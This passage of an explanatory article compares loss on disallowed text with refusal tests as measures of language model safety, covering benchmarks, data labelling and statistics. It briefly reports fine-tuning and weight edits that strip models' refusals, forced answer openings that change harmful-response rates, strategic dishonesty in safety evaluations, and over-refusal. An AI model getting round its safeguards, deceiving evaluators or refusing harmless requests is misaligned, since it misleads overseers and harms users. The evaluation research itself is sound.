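# Loss on disallowed content as a measure of language model safety

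## What a loss measures and what a refusal test measures

Loss on disallowed content measures how well a language model predicts the kinds of text its developer does not want it to produce, such as sexual material or instructions for making weapons. The model's loss on a passage falls as its predictions improve. Researchers sometimes treat a high loss as a sign of safety, because a model that predicts weapons text badly would be little help to someone who wants a weapon. The measure is easy to compute, since it needs only a collection of text and one pass of the model over it. It is also continuous, so it can show changes too small to alter any single answer.

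The usual alternative is a refusal test, in which researchers send the model harmful requests and count how many it declines. This takes more work than computing a loss and gives only a yes or no for each request, but it measures the behaviour most people mean when they call a chatbot safe. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

### Token probability, loss and perplexity

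A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the preceding tokens. To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, a researcher runs it through the model and records the probability the model assigned to each token in it.

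The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(T)]

where p(t) is the probability of token t given all the tokens before it. The unit is the nat. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, a token with probability one half adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing at each step, so that a loss of 1.5 nats is a perplexity of about 4.5.

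Training consists largely of reducing the loss. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the loss is low on a very large body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is any later training of the same weights on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, either by having it imitate written refusals or by rewarding preferred answers. Researchers call the resulting models "aligned".

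Further fine-tuning can undo some of that work even when the data are harmless. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat on a set of dialogues with summaries. Its harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate for another chat model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

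### Document loss, compliance loss and refusal loss

The formula applies to any text, so "loss" in a safety paper can refer to different quantities. Document loss is the loss on ordinary text from a content domain (a category of text with a common subject, such as virology), with no user request before it. Compliance loss is the loss on a harmful answer given the request for it, averaged over only the answer's tokens. Refusal loss is computed the same way for a refusal. A rise in document loss or compliance loss looks like an improvement in safety, but a rise in refusal loss is a warning sign.

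| Loss | What a rise would suggest about safety | A second explanation of the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| Document loss | The model knows less about the disallowed subject | Chat training has made the model worse at plain text of every kind |
| Compliance loss | The model is less likely to give harmful answers | Something has damaged the model generally, or it now favours a harmful answer in other words |
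| Refusal loss | The model is less likely to refuse | The model still refuses, in wording unlike the reference refusal |

These second explanations are all plausible. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the loss of 13 chat models on a sample of the Pile, a large collection of web text. Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.975 nats, a perplexity of nearly 400, while Qwen 7B had a loss of 2.259 nats. Gemma 7B's high loss is unlikely to mean that it lacks information about the subjects people write about on the web. Arditi and colleagues point out that some chat models do badly on text without the conversational format used in their training, and that Gemma 7B in particular has a high loss on text unlike its own output.

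Compliance loss can rise when a model's ordinary abilities are damaged. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a model they had fine-tuned on partly harmful data. The loss on harmful answers rose and the harmful-response rate fell, but the model's accuracy on its ordinary task also fell sharply. Refusal loss has a different weakness in that it depends on the reference text. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 6.74 nats on a stock refusal and 1.23 nats on safe responses specific to each request, with the same weights and the same four harmful requests.

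It also matters whether the model has already seen the text. Training loss is the loss on examples the model was trained on, which it may have memorised, and held-out loss is the loss on examples the researcher kept back. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two compliance losses, one on the harmful request-and-answer pairs in the fine-tuning data and one on pairs the model never saw. In experiments from *Booster* (2024), compliance loss was consistent with behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful pairs lowered both losses, so the change went beyond memorised answers, and the harmful-response rate rose. Fine-tuning on SST2, a harmless collection of film-review sentences, slightly raised the compliance loss on the harmful training pairs and left the harmful-response rate almost unchanged.

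Refusal loss has a more mixed record in the same survey. Huang and colleagues call it "alignment loss" and measure it on the examples that taught the model to refuse. Fifty passes over 1,000 examples had brought it almost to zero. Both the loss and the harmful-response rate then rose as the share of harmful data in later fine-tuning grew. When they ran the same fine-tuning on a model without any safety training, the harmful-response rate also rose, but the refusal loss started high and stayed level. That model had not learned to refuse, so its refusal loss had little room to rise.

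### The anatomy of a refusal test

A refusal test begins with a list of harmful requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, assembled 440 of them, ten in each of 44 categories. They used equal numbers because earlier test sets leaned towards a few subjects, with about a third as many requests on self-harm as on fraud. Models treat categories differently. Nearly all of the more than 50 models tested refused most requests connected with harassment, whereas only one, Gemini-1.5-flash, consistently refused to give legal advice. A single refusal rate is therefore an average over the subjects the test's designers chose. Xie and colleagues also rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages, and the rewrites changed how often models complied.

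The researcher then sends each request to the model and records the answer. Many tests take one answer per request. Arditi and colleagues, for example, always took the most probable token at each step, which makes the answer repeatable but leaves out less likely ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced at least one harmful output for significantly more requests. This matters in deployment because a model that receives a million requests a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, will produce about one harmful output a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour. They then use the largest probabilities from a small test to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries.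 This probability is continuous, like a loss, but it covers every answer that shows the behaviour, whereas compliance loss scores one fixed string.

Next, a judge labels the answers. The judge can be a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model. Arditi and colleagues used twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. Xie and colleagues instead count an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology. They count everything else as refusal, including an answer that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing useful. Partial refusals are hard to label under any rule. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes replacing a judge that had wrongly counted them as refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines another source of error,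 refusal phrases inside harmful answers. To test candidate judges, Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels. Small models fine-tuned on such labels agreed with people over 80% of the time.

The labels yield two figures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the harmful-response rate is the share that receive an answer the judge labels harmful. Many papers call the harmful-response rate the attack success rate or the harmful score. The two rates need not add up to 100%. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model in Arditi and colleagues' study replied that the evidence shows it is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Another model said that it could not help and then helped, so its answer counted as both.

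A sound refusal test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. XSTest, a common benchmark for it, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, ran XSTest on the base model Olmo-3-7B and fixed the opening words of its answers. When every answer had to begin with "I'm sorry", the model refused both safe and unsafe prompts, including a question about stopping a Python process. Refusal tests don't measure loss of ordinary ability, so *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists a programming benchmark alongside XSTest and a test of harmful compliance.

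### Why document loss cannot identify refusal

Document loss measures the probability a model assigns to a text about a subject, while refusal depends on the probability it assigns to an answer given a request. Training can change one while barely changing the other, because the model can respond differently when a request is present. A model can decline every question about explosives despite knowing the subject thoroughly, or try to help even though it knows very little.

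Arditi and colleagues come close to showing directly that loss on disallowed content does not measure refusal. When they edited a version of Llama-3 8B to stop it refusing, its refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while its loss on the Pile rose only from 2.348 to 2.362. Such edits changed that loss by less than 0.03 nats in all 13 of their models. Loss was also a poor guide to refusal across the unedited models, which all refused nearly all the harmful requests even though their losses on the Pile ranged from 1.862 to 5.975. The Pile is general text, so these figures do not measure loss on a disallowed domain, and they could in principle miss a change confined to weapons text. But inferring refusal from loss on a domain requires some reason to think that text in that domain behaves differently, and the edit provides none.

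Wang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B with two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing. On unsafe requests, the harmful-response rate was 42.4% with one opening and 0.2% with the other. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its document loss on any text was also the same and could not account for the difference. This was a base model with a forced opening, which is very different from a deployed chatbot, but the argument does not depend on the type of model.

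*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models that have knowledge they won't use. The researchers measured separately whether a model produces harmful content, refuses, recognises a harmful request and can explain the harm. After they removed selected weights, some models refused almost everything that touched on harmful material, even when asked only whether a request was harmful. The researchers call this a "refusal gate" and have to get past it before they can find out which abilities remain.

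Arditi and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, willingness without knowledge. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, an edited Gemma 7B gave a recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is closer to a bath product than an explosive. The answer matched no refusal phrase on their list, and their safety classifier did not mark it as harmful. Under Xie and colleagues' content rule, an answer of no use to the person asking would count as a refusal. A model's ignorance can therefore raise its refusal rate, so a refusal test that reports only one number can mix willingness with knowledge, the two properties it is supposed to separate.

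It is still reasonable to care about document loss, because refusals can fail. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge cannot supply it, even to a user who gets around the refusals. High document loss is some evidence that the model lacks this knowledge, once the researcher has ruled out general damage and unfamiliar formatting as causes. But loss only helps show what the model could provide, so the researcher needs to make a request and examine the answer to find out whether the model would provide it.

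### A worked example with 100 tokens

Compliance loss does include the request, so it should track refusal more closely. How much more closely depends on which part of the answer safety training changes. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

A harmful answer has 100 tokens. Before safety training, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.6, and the other 99 have an average loss of 1.5 nats each. Safety training cuts the probability of the first token to 0.02 and leaves the rest alone. The two sums are:

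Before: (−ln 0.6 + 99 × 1.5) / 100 = (0.511 + 148.5) / 100 = 1.490 nats

After: (−ln 0.02 + 99 × 1.5) / 100 = (3.912 + 148.5) / 100 = 1.524 nats

In ordinary sampling, the model used to open with that token 60 times in 100 and now does so twice, and the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of 30. But the loss has risen by only 0.034 nats, and perplexity from about 4.44 to 4.59, which could pass for noise on a graph. The rise is small because the logarithm of 30 is only 3.40 nats, and the loss averages this over 100 tokens. It would be a tenth as large for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and larger and easier to see if fewer tokens were scored.

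| Tokens scored | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.511 | 3.912 | 3.401 |
| First five | 1.302 | 1.982 | 0.680 |
| All 100 | 1.490 | 1.524 | 0.034 |

The example is extreme, but there is good evidence that older chat models resemble it. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that aligned models and their base versions gave to each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They also made a base model, Llama-2-7B, look much safer just by starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", which cut its harmful-response rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a formal explanation. A model already tends strongly to continue an answer the way it began, so standard safety training mostly affects the early tokens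 and has little effect on the later ones.

If the first token of one harmful answer becomes rare, its probability may have shifted to a refusal or to another way of complying. Scoring the opening of a refusal instead addresses this more directly. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals, often just "I", and use the total as a quick proxy for whether the model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" under Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That opening accounts for about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled responses. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a score that requires no generated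 answer, but it is far from a substitute for reading one. A fixed window of tokens is also crude. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead identifies the tokens that matter for safety by comparing their probabilities in the aligned and base models.

Some safety training also changes the model's probabilities beyond the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and its probabilities then differed from the base model's well into the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports a large difference from the base model that persists across token positions on safety data. In the 100-token example, a method of this kind might also add half a nat to the loss on each of the 99 later tokens. The compliance loss would then show an obvious rise, from 1.490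 to 2.019, although the first token would be as rare as before.

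## How a loss measure for a content domain is built

A model's loss on "weapons text" depends on the text as much as on the model. The researcher has to decide what counts as weapons text, collect examples, remove passages included by mistake and choose how to average the results. Each decision can change the measured loss, and most of them also arise for compliance loss.

### Categories and inclusion rules

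Building a loss measure starts with a taxonomy, a list of the categories of text to measure. Published taxonomies use similar names for different material. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) includes definitions from 17 of them. OpenAI's moderation category "sexual" covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement. Microsoft's Azure category of the same name covers language about anatomical organs, romantic relationships and sexual acts, which could include a biology lesson. Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, has a category for responses that enable, encourage or endorse the creation of "indiscriminate weapons", so an article about hunting rifles would fall outside it. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset with its own taxonomy, has three categories that correspond to OpenAI's single category "violence", including "Guns and Illegal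 Weapons".

A taxonomy can also divide some harms more finely than others. *BELLS-O* (2026) rejected some existing taxonomies because they had several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. A plain average over those categories would give cyber attacks several times the weight of the other three combined.

Inclusion rules then determine which texts belong in a category. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has annotators judge surface wording, intent and actionable detail separately. A text that quotes harmful content without endorsing it is safe on intent, and one that asks for harmful instructions without giving any is safe on actionable detail. Researchers who each apply a different one of these tests will get different domains.

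Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction when labelling web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. A "topical" page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report on a violent event does, while a "toxic" page promotes the harm or explains how to do it. In their examples, an IBM article on ethical hacking is topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. Toxic pages made up 2.1–4.1% of the web datasets they studied and topical pages 3.4–10.6%, so a domain defined by subject alone would probably consist mostly of topical pages. Even people find the two hard to tell apart. Two experts who independently labelled 491 pages reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the five harm categories was for weapons.

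### What a weapons domain can contain

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, grade harmful text by severity as well as by subject. For each of 11 topics, they define four levels above "safe", using seven considerations such as whether a text discusses, instructs or endorses, and how graphic it is. For weapons, level 1 includes toy weapons, the safe use of licensed weapons, and news reports without graphic detail. Level 2 includes advice on obtaining weapons that is too general to act on directly. Level 3 includes detailed instructions for illegally buying or transporting weapons, and level 4 includes instructions for making prohibited weapons, such as chemical or nuclear ones.

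Any of this could turn up in a domain called "weapons", and a model needs different knowledge to predict each kind of text.

| Text in the domain | What helps a model predict it | What a rise in loss might mean |
|---|---|---|
| News report of a shooting | Journalistic phrasing, names, places | The model has become worse at news |
| History of an arms race | Dates, people, events | The model knows less history |
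| Hobbyists discussing rifles | Slang, brands, part numbers | The model has seen less of this kind of forum |
| Instructions for a prohibited weapon | Materials, quantities, order of steps | The model knows less about making the weapon |

Only the last row is close to what worries a developer, and it may be a small part of the domain. If instructions make up 5% of the tokens and their loss rises by 1 nat while everything else stays the same, the loss for the whole domain rises by 0.05 nats. A rise of 0.053 nats on everything except the instructions would raise the domain's loss by the same amount, even though the model would predict the instructions as well as before.

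Splitting the domain by severity helps, but severity is not the same as technical knowledge. Level 4 for weapons also includes text that only expresses excitement about extreme weapons, which a model could predict well without knowing any chemistry. Level 3 for sexual content includes both condom advertisements and detailed descriptions of sexual acts. A researcher interested in dangerous knowledge would do better to separate instructions from other text. A safety classifier's confidence cannot replace this sorting, since Yin and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to "unsafe" was only weakly related to the severity of the text.

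### Collecting and labelling the text

Much of the text for such domains comes from web crawls, and the choice of crawl affects the mixture. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, built a five-trillion-token English dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They left out Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and United States patents, among other sources, because they expected developers to add those separately. A weapons domain drawn from RefinedWeb would therefore lack encyclopedia articles, patents and hobbyist discussions on Reddit. They also found that the archive's ready-made text files contained menus and advertisements, which would count towards a loss like any other words.

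The researcher then has to label the collected pages, and labeling them by web address takes the least computation. Penedo and colleagues filtered adult pages by address alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million websites and a score for suspicious words in the address. They avoided machine-learning filters because these could introduce biases, and they noted that rules matching words in a page's text easily block medical and legal pages. An address filter can also run before any compute-intensive processing.

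Address filters also make mistakes. When Penedo and colleagues ran the blocklist on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They inspected the most frequent matches by hand and found harmless blogging platforms and popular-culture news sites. There were fewer than 100 of these sites, but they made up a significant part of the filtered data because each had thousands of pages. The method also works much better for subjects like pornography, which tends to be on dedicated sites, than for subjects like weapons, since instructions for a weapon could be on almost any site. The blocklist had about 4.5 million entries for adult websites and 390 for hate and racism, but no category for weapons.

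Word lists are matched against the text of the page itself, but they ignore what the words mean. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a collection of historical newspapers in which one common swear word always referred to a female dog or another animal. Lists also differ in the content they catch. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied two lists to the same samples of Common Crawl. The most common matches for one were words connected with pornography, while those for the other, a list of hate-speech terms, included "slave" and "married to".

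A trained classifier can take more of the context into account, but classifiers disagree too. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the classifier Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a classifier built with the FastText library had flagged. Two teams could therefore both report a loss on "harmful text" while scoring largely different sentences.

Language models are attractive as labellers because they can follow written inclusion rules. Mendu and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-4 Omni and compared its labels with those of their experts. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged pages that are really toxic) with recall (the share of toxic pages that the labeller flags). The prompt scored 0.83 with GPT-4 Omni but 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B, which flagged only 23% of the toxic pages. With GPT-4 Omni, F1 also varied by subject, from 0.88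 for sexual material to 0.67 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute this gap to pages that report hateful statements without supporting them.

Such errors can spread when researchers use a language model's labels to train a smaller classifier for the rest of a corpus, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also did. Mendu and colleagues' small classifier had an F1 of 0.91 for sexual material and 0.51 for hate and violence, measured against the prompt's labels. Most of its false positives were again news-style reports. A domain of violent text built this way is therefore likely to contain more misplaced pages than a domain of sexual text, and its loss will be harder to interpret.

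### Thresholds, duplicates and training overlap

Most labellers produce a score, so the researcher also has to choose a cutoff. In the corpus that *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes, 73.6% of samples scored below 0.2 for toxicity and 4.14% scored above 0.5. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the toxic domain more than six times as large, and most of the new text would be mild or ambiguous. When scores are whole numbers, thousands of documents can share the score at the cutoff. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used a language model to score documents from 0 to 5, then chose at random among those tied at the cutoff. It also excluded documents whose scores the software could not read, which could bias the domain if those documents were unusual.

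A cutoff for whole documents also lets in a lot of text on other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but a token-by-token method identified only half the tokens in those documents as medical. Half the tokens in a "medical" loss on those documents would therefore be about something else. Scoring only the relevant tokens would avoid this if the token labels were accurate enough. A simpler check is to repeat the measurement at several cutoffs, much as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) did when it tested toxicity filters for training data.

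Next, the researcher removes duplicates. A passage that appears a thousand times in the test set counts a thousand times in the average, and a model has probably learned to predict such common text well. The largest groups of near-duplicates in RefinedWeb each had hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them standard notices about cookies or JavaScript. Penedo and colleagues found near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many five-token sequences two documents share. With their settings, it would catch about 76% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and 99.4% of those with a similarity of 0.8, so some fairly close copies would remain. They then deleted any stretch of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one place. They acknowledge that this can cut a text mid-sentence. Broken sentences are harder to predict, so the cleaning could raise the loss.

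Overlap with the model's training data needs a separate check, since the model may have memorised some of the test documents. The same matching techniques can compare the two sets if the researcher has access to both, but often they don't. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or its results. Researchers also can't safely assume that a developer's quality filter kept harmful text out of training. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiments, one such filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful.

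### Length, context and scoring

A model's predictions usually improve as it reads more of a passage, because it has little context at the start. A domain of short forum posts can therefore have a higher loss than a domain of long articles even if the model knows both subjects equally well. Evaluators usually address this by scoring windows of a fixed length. In *GatedV*, a comparison of two model designs, Yu and Zhou (2026) scored one window of 256 tokens from each of 2,048 documents, so every document had the same weight and the same amount of context. The drawback is that a short window from the start of a long manual might contain only its title and introduction.

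A page's length can also affect its label. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, by dividing each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score, so a long page had more chances than a short one to cross the cutoff.

If documents differ in length, the researcher also has to choose how to average their losses. Yu and Zhou divide the total loss by the total number of tokens, which gives long documents more influence. The alternative is to compute the mean loss for each document and average those means. In a domain with one manual of 10,000 tokens at a loss of 2.0 nats per token and 100 posts of 50 tokens each at 4.0, averaging over tokens gives 2.67 and averaging over documents gives 3.98, from the same predictions. Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so researchers comparing models with different vocabularies need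 a common unit, such as loss per character.

### Subtracting a reference model's loss

A raw loss combines two things, how unpredictable the text is and how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction. Serial numbers are hard for every model to predict, so a weapons catalogue full of them would have a high loss even for a model that knew a great deal about weapons. A second model can serve as a reference. For content domain d, the change in loss is

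ΔL(d) = L(d, model) − L(d, reference)

where both models score the same documents. Much of the text's own unpredictability is in both losses and cancels out. *DoReMi* (2023), a method for choosing the mixture of training data, uses a difference of this kind, which it calls excess loss. One of its simulations includes a very noisy domain that the model already predicts as well as anything could. The raw loss there is high but there is nothing left to learn, so the method can reduce that domain's share of the training data.

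The result still depends on the reference. *DoGE* (2023) reports the shares that DoReMi assigned to the same training sources with small models of different sizes. DoReMi gave CommonCrawl a share of 0.27 with a 60-million-parameter model and 0.38 with an 82-million-parameter one. These shares result from a whole training procedure, so they are only indirect evidence about a single subtraction, but they are a good reason to keep the same reference throughout a comparison.

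The natural reference for a safety measure is the same model before the change under study, because it has the same vocabulary and mostly the same training data. The researcher should also compute the change in loss on ordinary text, because a model whose loss has risen by 0.20 nats on weapons text and 0.18 on gardening text has mostly become worse at predicting text in general.

### Putting an interval on the difference

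Another sample of weapons documents would have given a slightly different answer. Researchers can estimate how different by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the documents they already have. Yu and Zhou's procedure needs no further training or scoring:

1. For each document, record the number of tokens and the difference between the two models' total losses.
2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some documents will appear more than once and others not at all.
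3. Divide the sum of the differences in the new sample by its number of tokens.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

For the smaller pair of models, the average difference was −0.0206 nats, with an interval from −0.0219 to −0.0194. The interval is narrow because both models score the same documents, so a difficult document raises both losses and affects the difference less.

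The procedure draws whole documents because tokens in the same document are related. A model that handles the subject of a page poorly will probably mispredict many of its words, and treating those words as independent would make the interval too narrow. *LABOR-LLM* (2024), which predicts people's careers, resamples whole individuals along with all their yearly records. Documents can also be related, for instance when many come from one website. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling groups of related test items and then items within each group, but warns that its intervals rest on only three or four groups. Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a shortage of text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) used 10,000 draws and still had wider intervals on its smaller test sets, one of which had 45 examples.

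These intervals account only for the choice of documents, not for variation between training runs or errors in labelling the domain. Yu and Zhou trained their smaller pair of models five times from different random starting points. The interval above corresponds to a fall in perplexity of roughly 1.9% to 2.2%, but the falls in the five runs ranged from 0.33% to 3.74%. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method works in general, rather than whether two particular models differ, needs several training runs.

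### Combining domains

To get a single score, the researcher gives each content domain d a weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the changes:

ΔL = w(1) × ΔL(1) + w(2) × ΔL(2) + … + w(n) × ΔL(n)

The weights can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose that, compared with its own earlier version, model A's loss has risen by 0.30 nats on sexual text and 0.02 on weapons text, while model B's has risen by 0.05 and 0.20 (both models are invented). With 90% of the weight on sexual text, A scores 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272 and B scores 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065.

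| Weight on sexual text | Weight on weapons text | Model A | Model B | Larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.272 | 0.065 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0.160 | 0.125 | A |
| 10% | 90% | 0.048 | 0.185 | B |

The ranking reverses when sexual text has about 42% of the weight. Resampling the documents would not reveal this, because both rankings could have very narrow intervals.

Researchers can also set weights without meaning to. If they pool all the documents and average the loss over tokens, each domain's weight is its share of the tokens. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes this problem in training, where equal numbers of prompts from each domain produced unequal shares of tokens because the responses varied in length. It replaces those shares with weights fixed in advance. In a collection of harmful text from the web, the accidental weights would probably favour sexual material, which is plentiful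 and easy to label, over instructions for making weapons.

There is no neutral set of weights to use instead. Weights based on how often users ask about each subject would count chemical weapons very differently from weights based on how much damage a harmful answer could do. It is better to publish the change in loss for each domain with its own interval, so that readers can apply the weights that suit their purpose.

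## Perplexity on toxic forum posts in Paloma and Dolma

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of text, including posts from three online communities known for hate speech. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues sampled 16 existing datasets, which they call sources, and divided the samples into domains using labels such as subreddit names and Wikipedia categories. They wanted to find out whether a model whose average perplexity falls is improving on all kinds of text or only some.

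Soon afterwards, *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) used Paloma while testing toxicity filters for a training corpus of three trillion tokens. Both projects came from the Allen Institute for AI and trained models of only about a billion parameters, far smaller than today's chatbots. They are still worth examining because they combine a filter for toxic text with a measurement of perplexity on toxic text, and a safety measure of this kind needs both.

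### The three forum sources

Magnusson and colleagues included the forums to measure a model's exposure to the social settings where toxic language arises. Earlier studies had found more hate speech and toxicity in all three than in mainstream sources such as Wikipedia or Twitter.

| Source | Text | What counts as one document |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan | The "Politically Incorrect" board of an anonymous forum, 2016–2019 | A whole thread, with information about the posts added as a header |
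| Gab | A lightly moderated alternative to Twitter, popular with the alt-right, 2016–2018 | A single post |
| Manosphere | Eight message boards and 56 subreddits with a shared masculinist ideology, 2006–2019 | A whole thread, with the author's name before each post |

The sources differ in the kind and amount of toxicity. The Manosphere corpus represents hatred of women specifically. Listed hate words appeared more often on Gab than on Twitter, but less often than on 4chan. "Toxic" describes each community as a whole, and because the samples are random, they also contain harmless posts. Magnusson and colleagues leave all three sources out of their headline comparison of training corpora.

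### Rules for a fair comparison

Magnusson and colleagues set five rules for comparing perplexities. The first two are that researchers should remove any training document that shares a paragraph with the test data, and that they should keep the training data in the same order for every model. To avoid chance matches, the software that checks for shared paragraphs ignores those with fewer than 13 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word. Many social media posts are that short, so a model could have trained on a short Gab post that is also in the test set.

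The other three rules concern the test. Each domain needs a large enough sample, because perplexity varies more between small samples. Paloma has about a million tokens from each forum source for validation and another million for testing. Models should also share a vocabulary. Where that is impossible, Magnusson and colleagues use loss per byte of text instead.

The last rule is to use the same input format. Paloma scores each document separately and splits any document too long for the model into non-overlapping pieces. The common alternative is to join unrelated documents end to end until they fill the model's input. Magnusson and colleagues compared the two formats using Pythia 1.4B on web text. With samples of 40 million tokens, perplexity was 16.18 for separate documents (standard deviation 0.03 across samples) and 20.07 for joined documents (standard deviation 3.25). The effect of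 changing the format can therefore be larger than many of the differences researchers want to measure.

To apply its rules, Paloma trained six models that were identical apart from the training corpus. A difference in perplexity between two of these models is therefore good evidence about the corpora, though not conclusive, because the budget allowed only one training run per corpus.

### Why short posts have a high perplexity

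Perplexity on the three forum sources closely followed average document length, and was high for the short posts from Gab and lower for the long threads from 4chan and the Manosphere. Magnusson and colleagues think the difference between the sources probably has little to do with particular kinds of toxicity and more to do with how models use very short or very long contexts. The lower perplexity on 4chan therefore may not mean that the models had learned more from its toxic text than from Gab's.

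The cause is the lack of context at the start of a document. Several hundred words into an argument, a model has seen the topic, the names involved and the phrases people are quoting, so the next words are easier to predict. A Gab post ends before that point, and Paloma scores each post separately, so the model has no earlier context when the next one starts.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's loss depends only on a token's position in the document. It averages 5.0 nats over the first 20 tokens, 4.0 over the next 180 and 3.0 after that. A post of 20 tokens then has a loss of 5.0 nats. A thread of 2,000 tokens has a loss of

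(20 × 5.0 + 180 × 4.0 + 1,800 × 3.0) / 2,000 = 3.11 nats

The last column below shows the hypothetical case in which the developer has also filtered the training data, raising the loss on every token by 0.10 nats.

| Format of 2,000 forum tokens | Loss | Perplexity | Perplexity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate posts of 20 tokens | 5.00 | 148 | 164 |
| One thread | 3.11 | 22.4 | 24.8 |

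The format accounts for a difference of 1.89 nats, almost 19 times the effect of the filter. A comparison between Gab and 4chan would therefore provide very little evidence about toxicity.

Comparing two models on the same source is much safer because the effect of length largely cancels, as it does when a researcher subtracts a reference model's loss. It may not cancel completely if one model uses long contexts better. This is a practical concern because Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of preparing Reddit discussions for training, from separate posts to whole threads, and got the best benchmark results with separate posts. A model trained on separate posts could plausibly handle 4chan's long threads differently from one trained on whole threads, even if both were trained on the same toxic words.

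Cutting every document to the same length would not fully solve the problem either, because 4chan documents begin with a header. Using short extracts would mean comparing Gab's posts with 4chan's formatting. A better test would remove the header and score individual posts from each forum without the posts before them.

### What a model is learning

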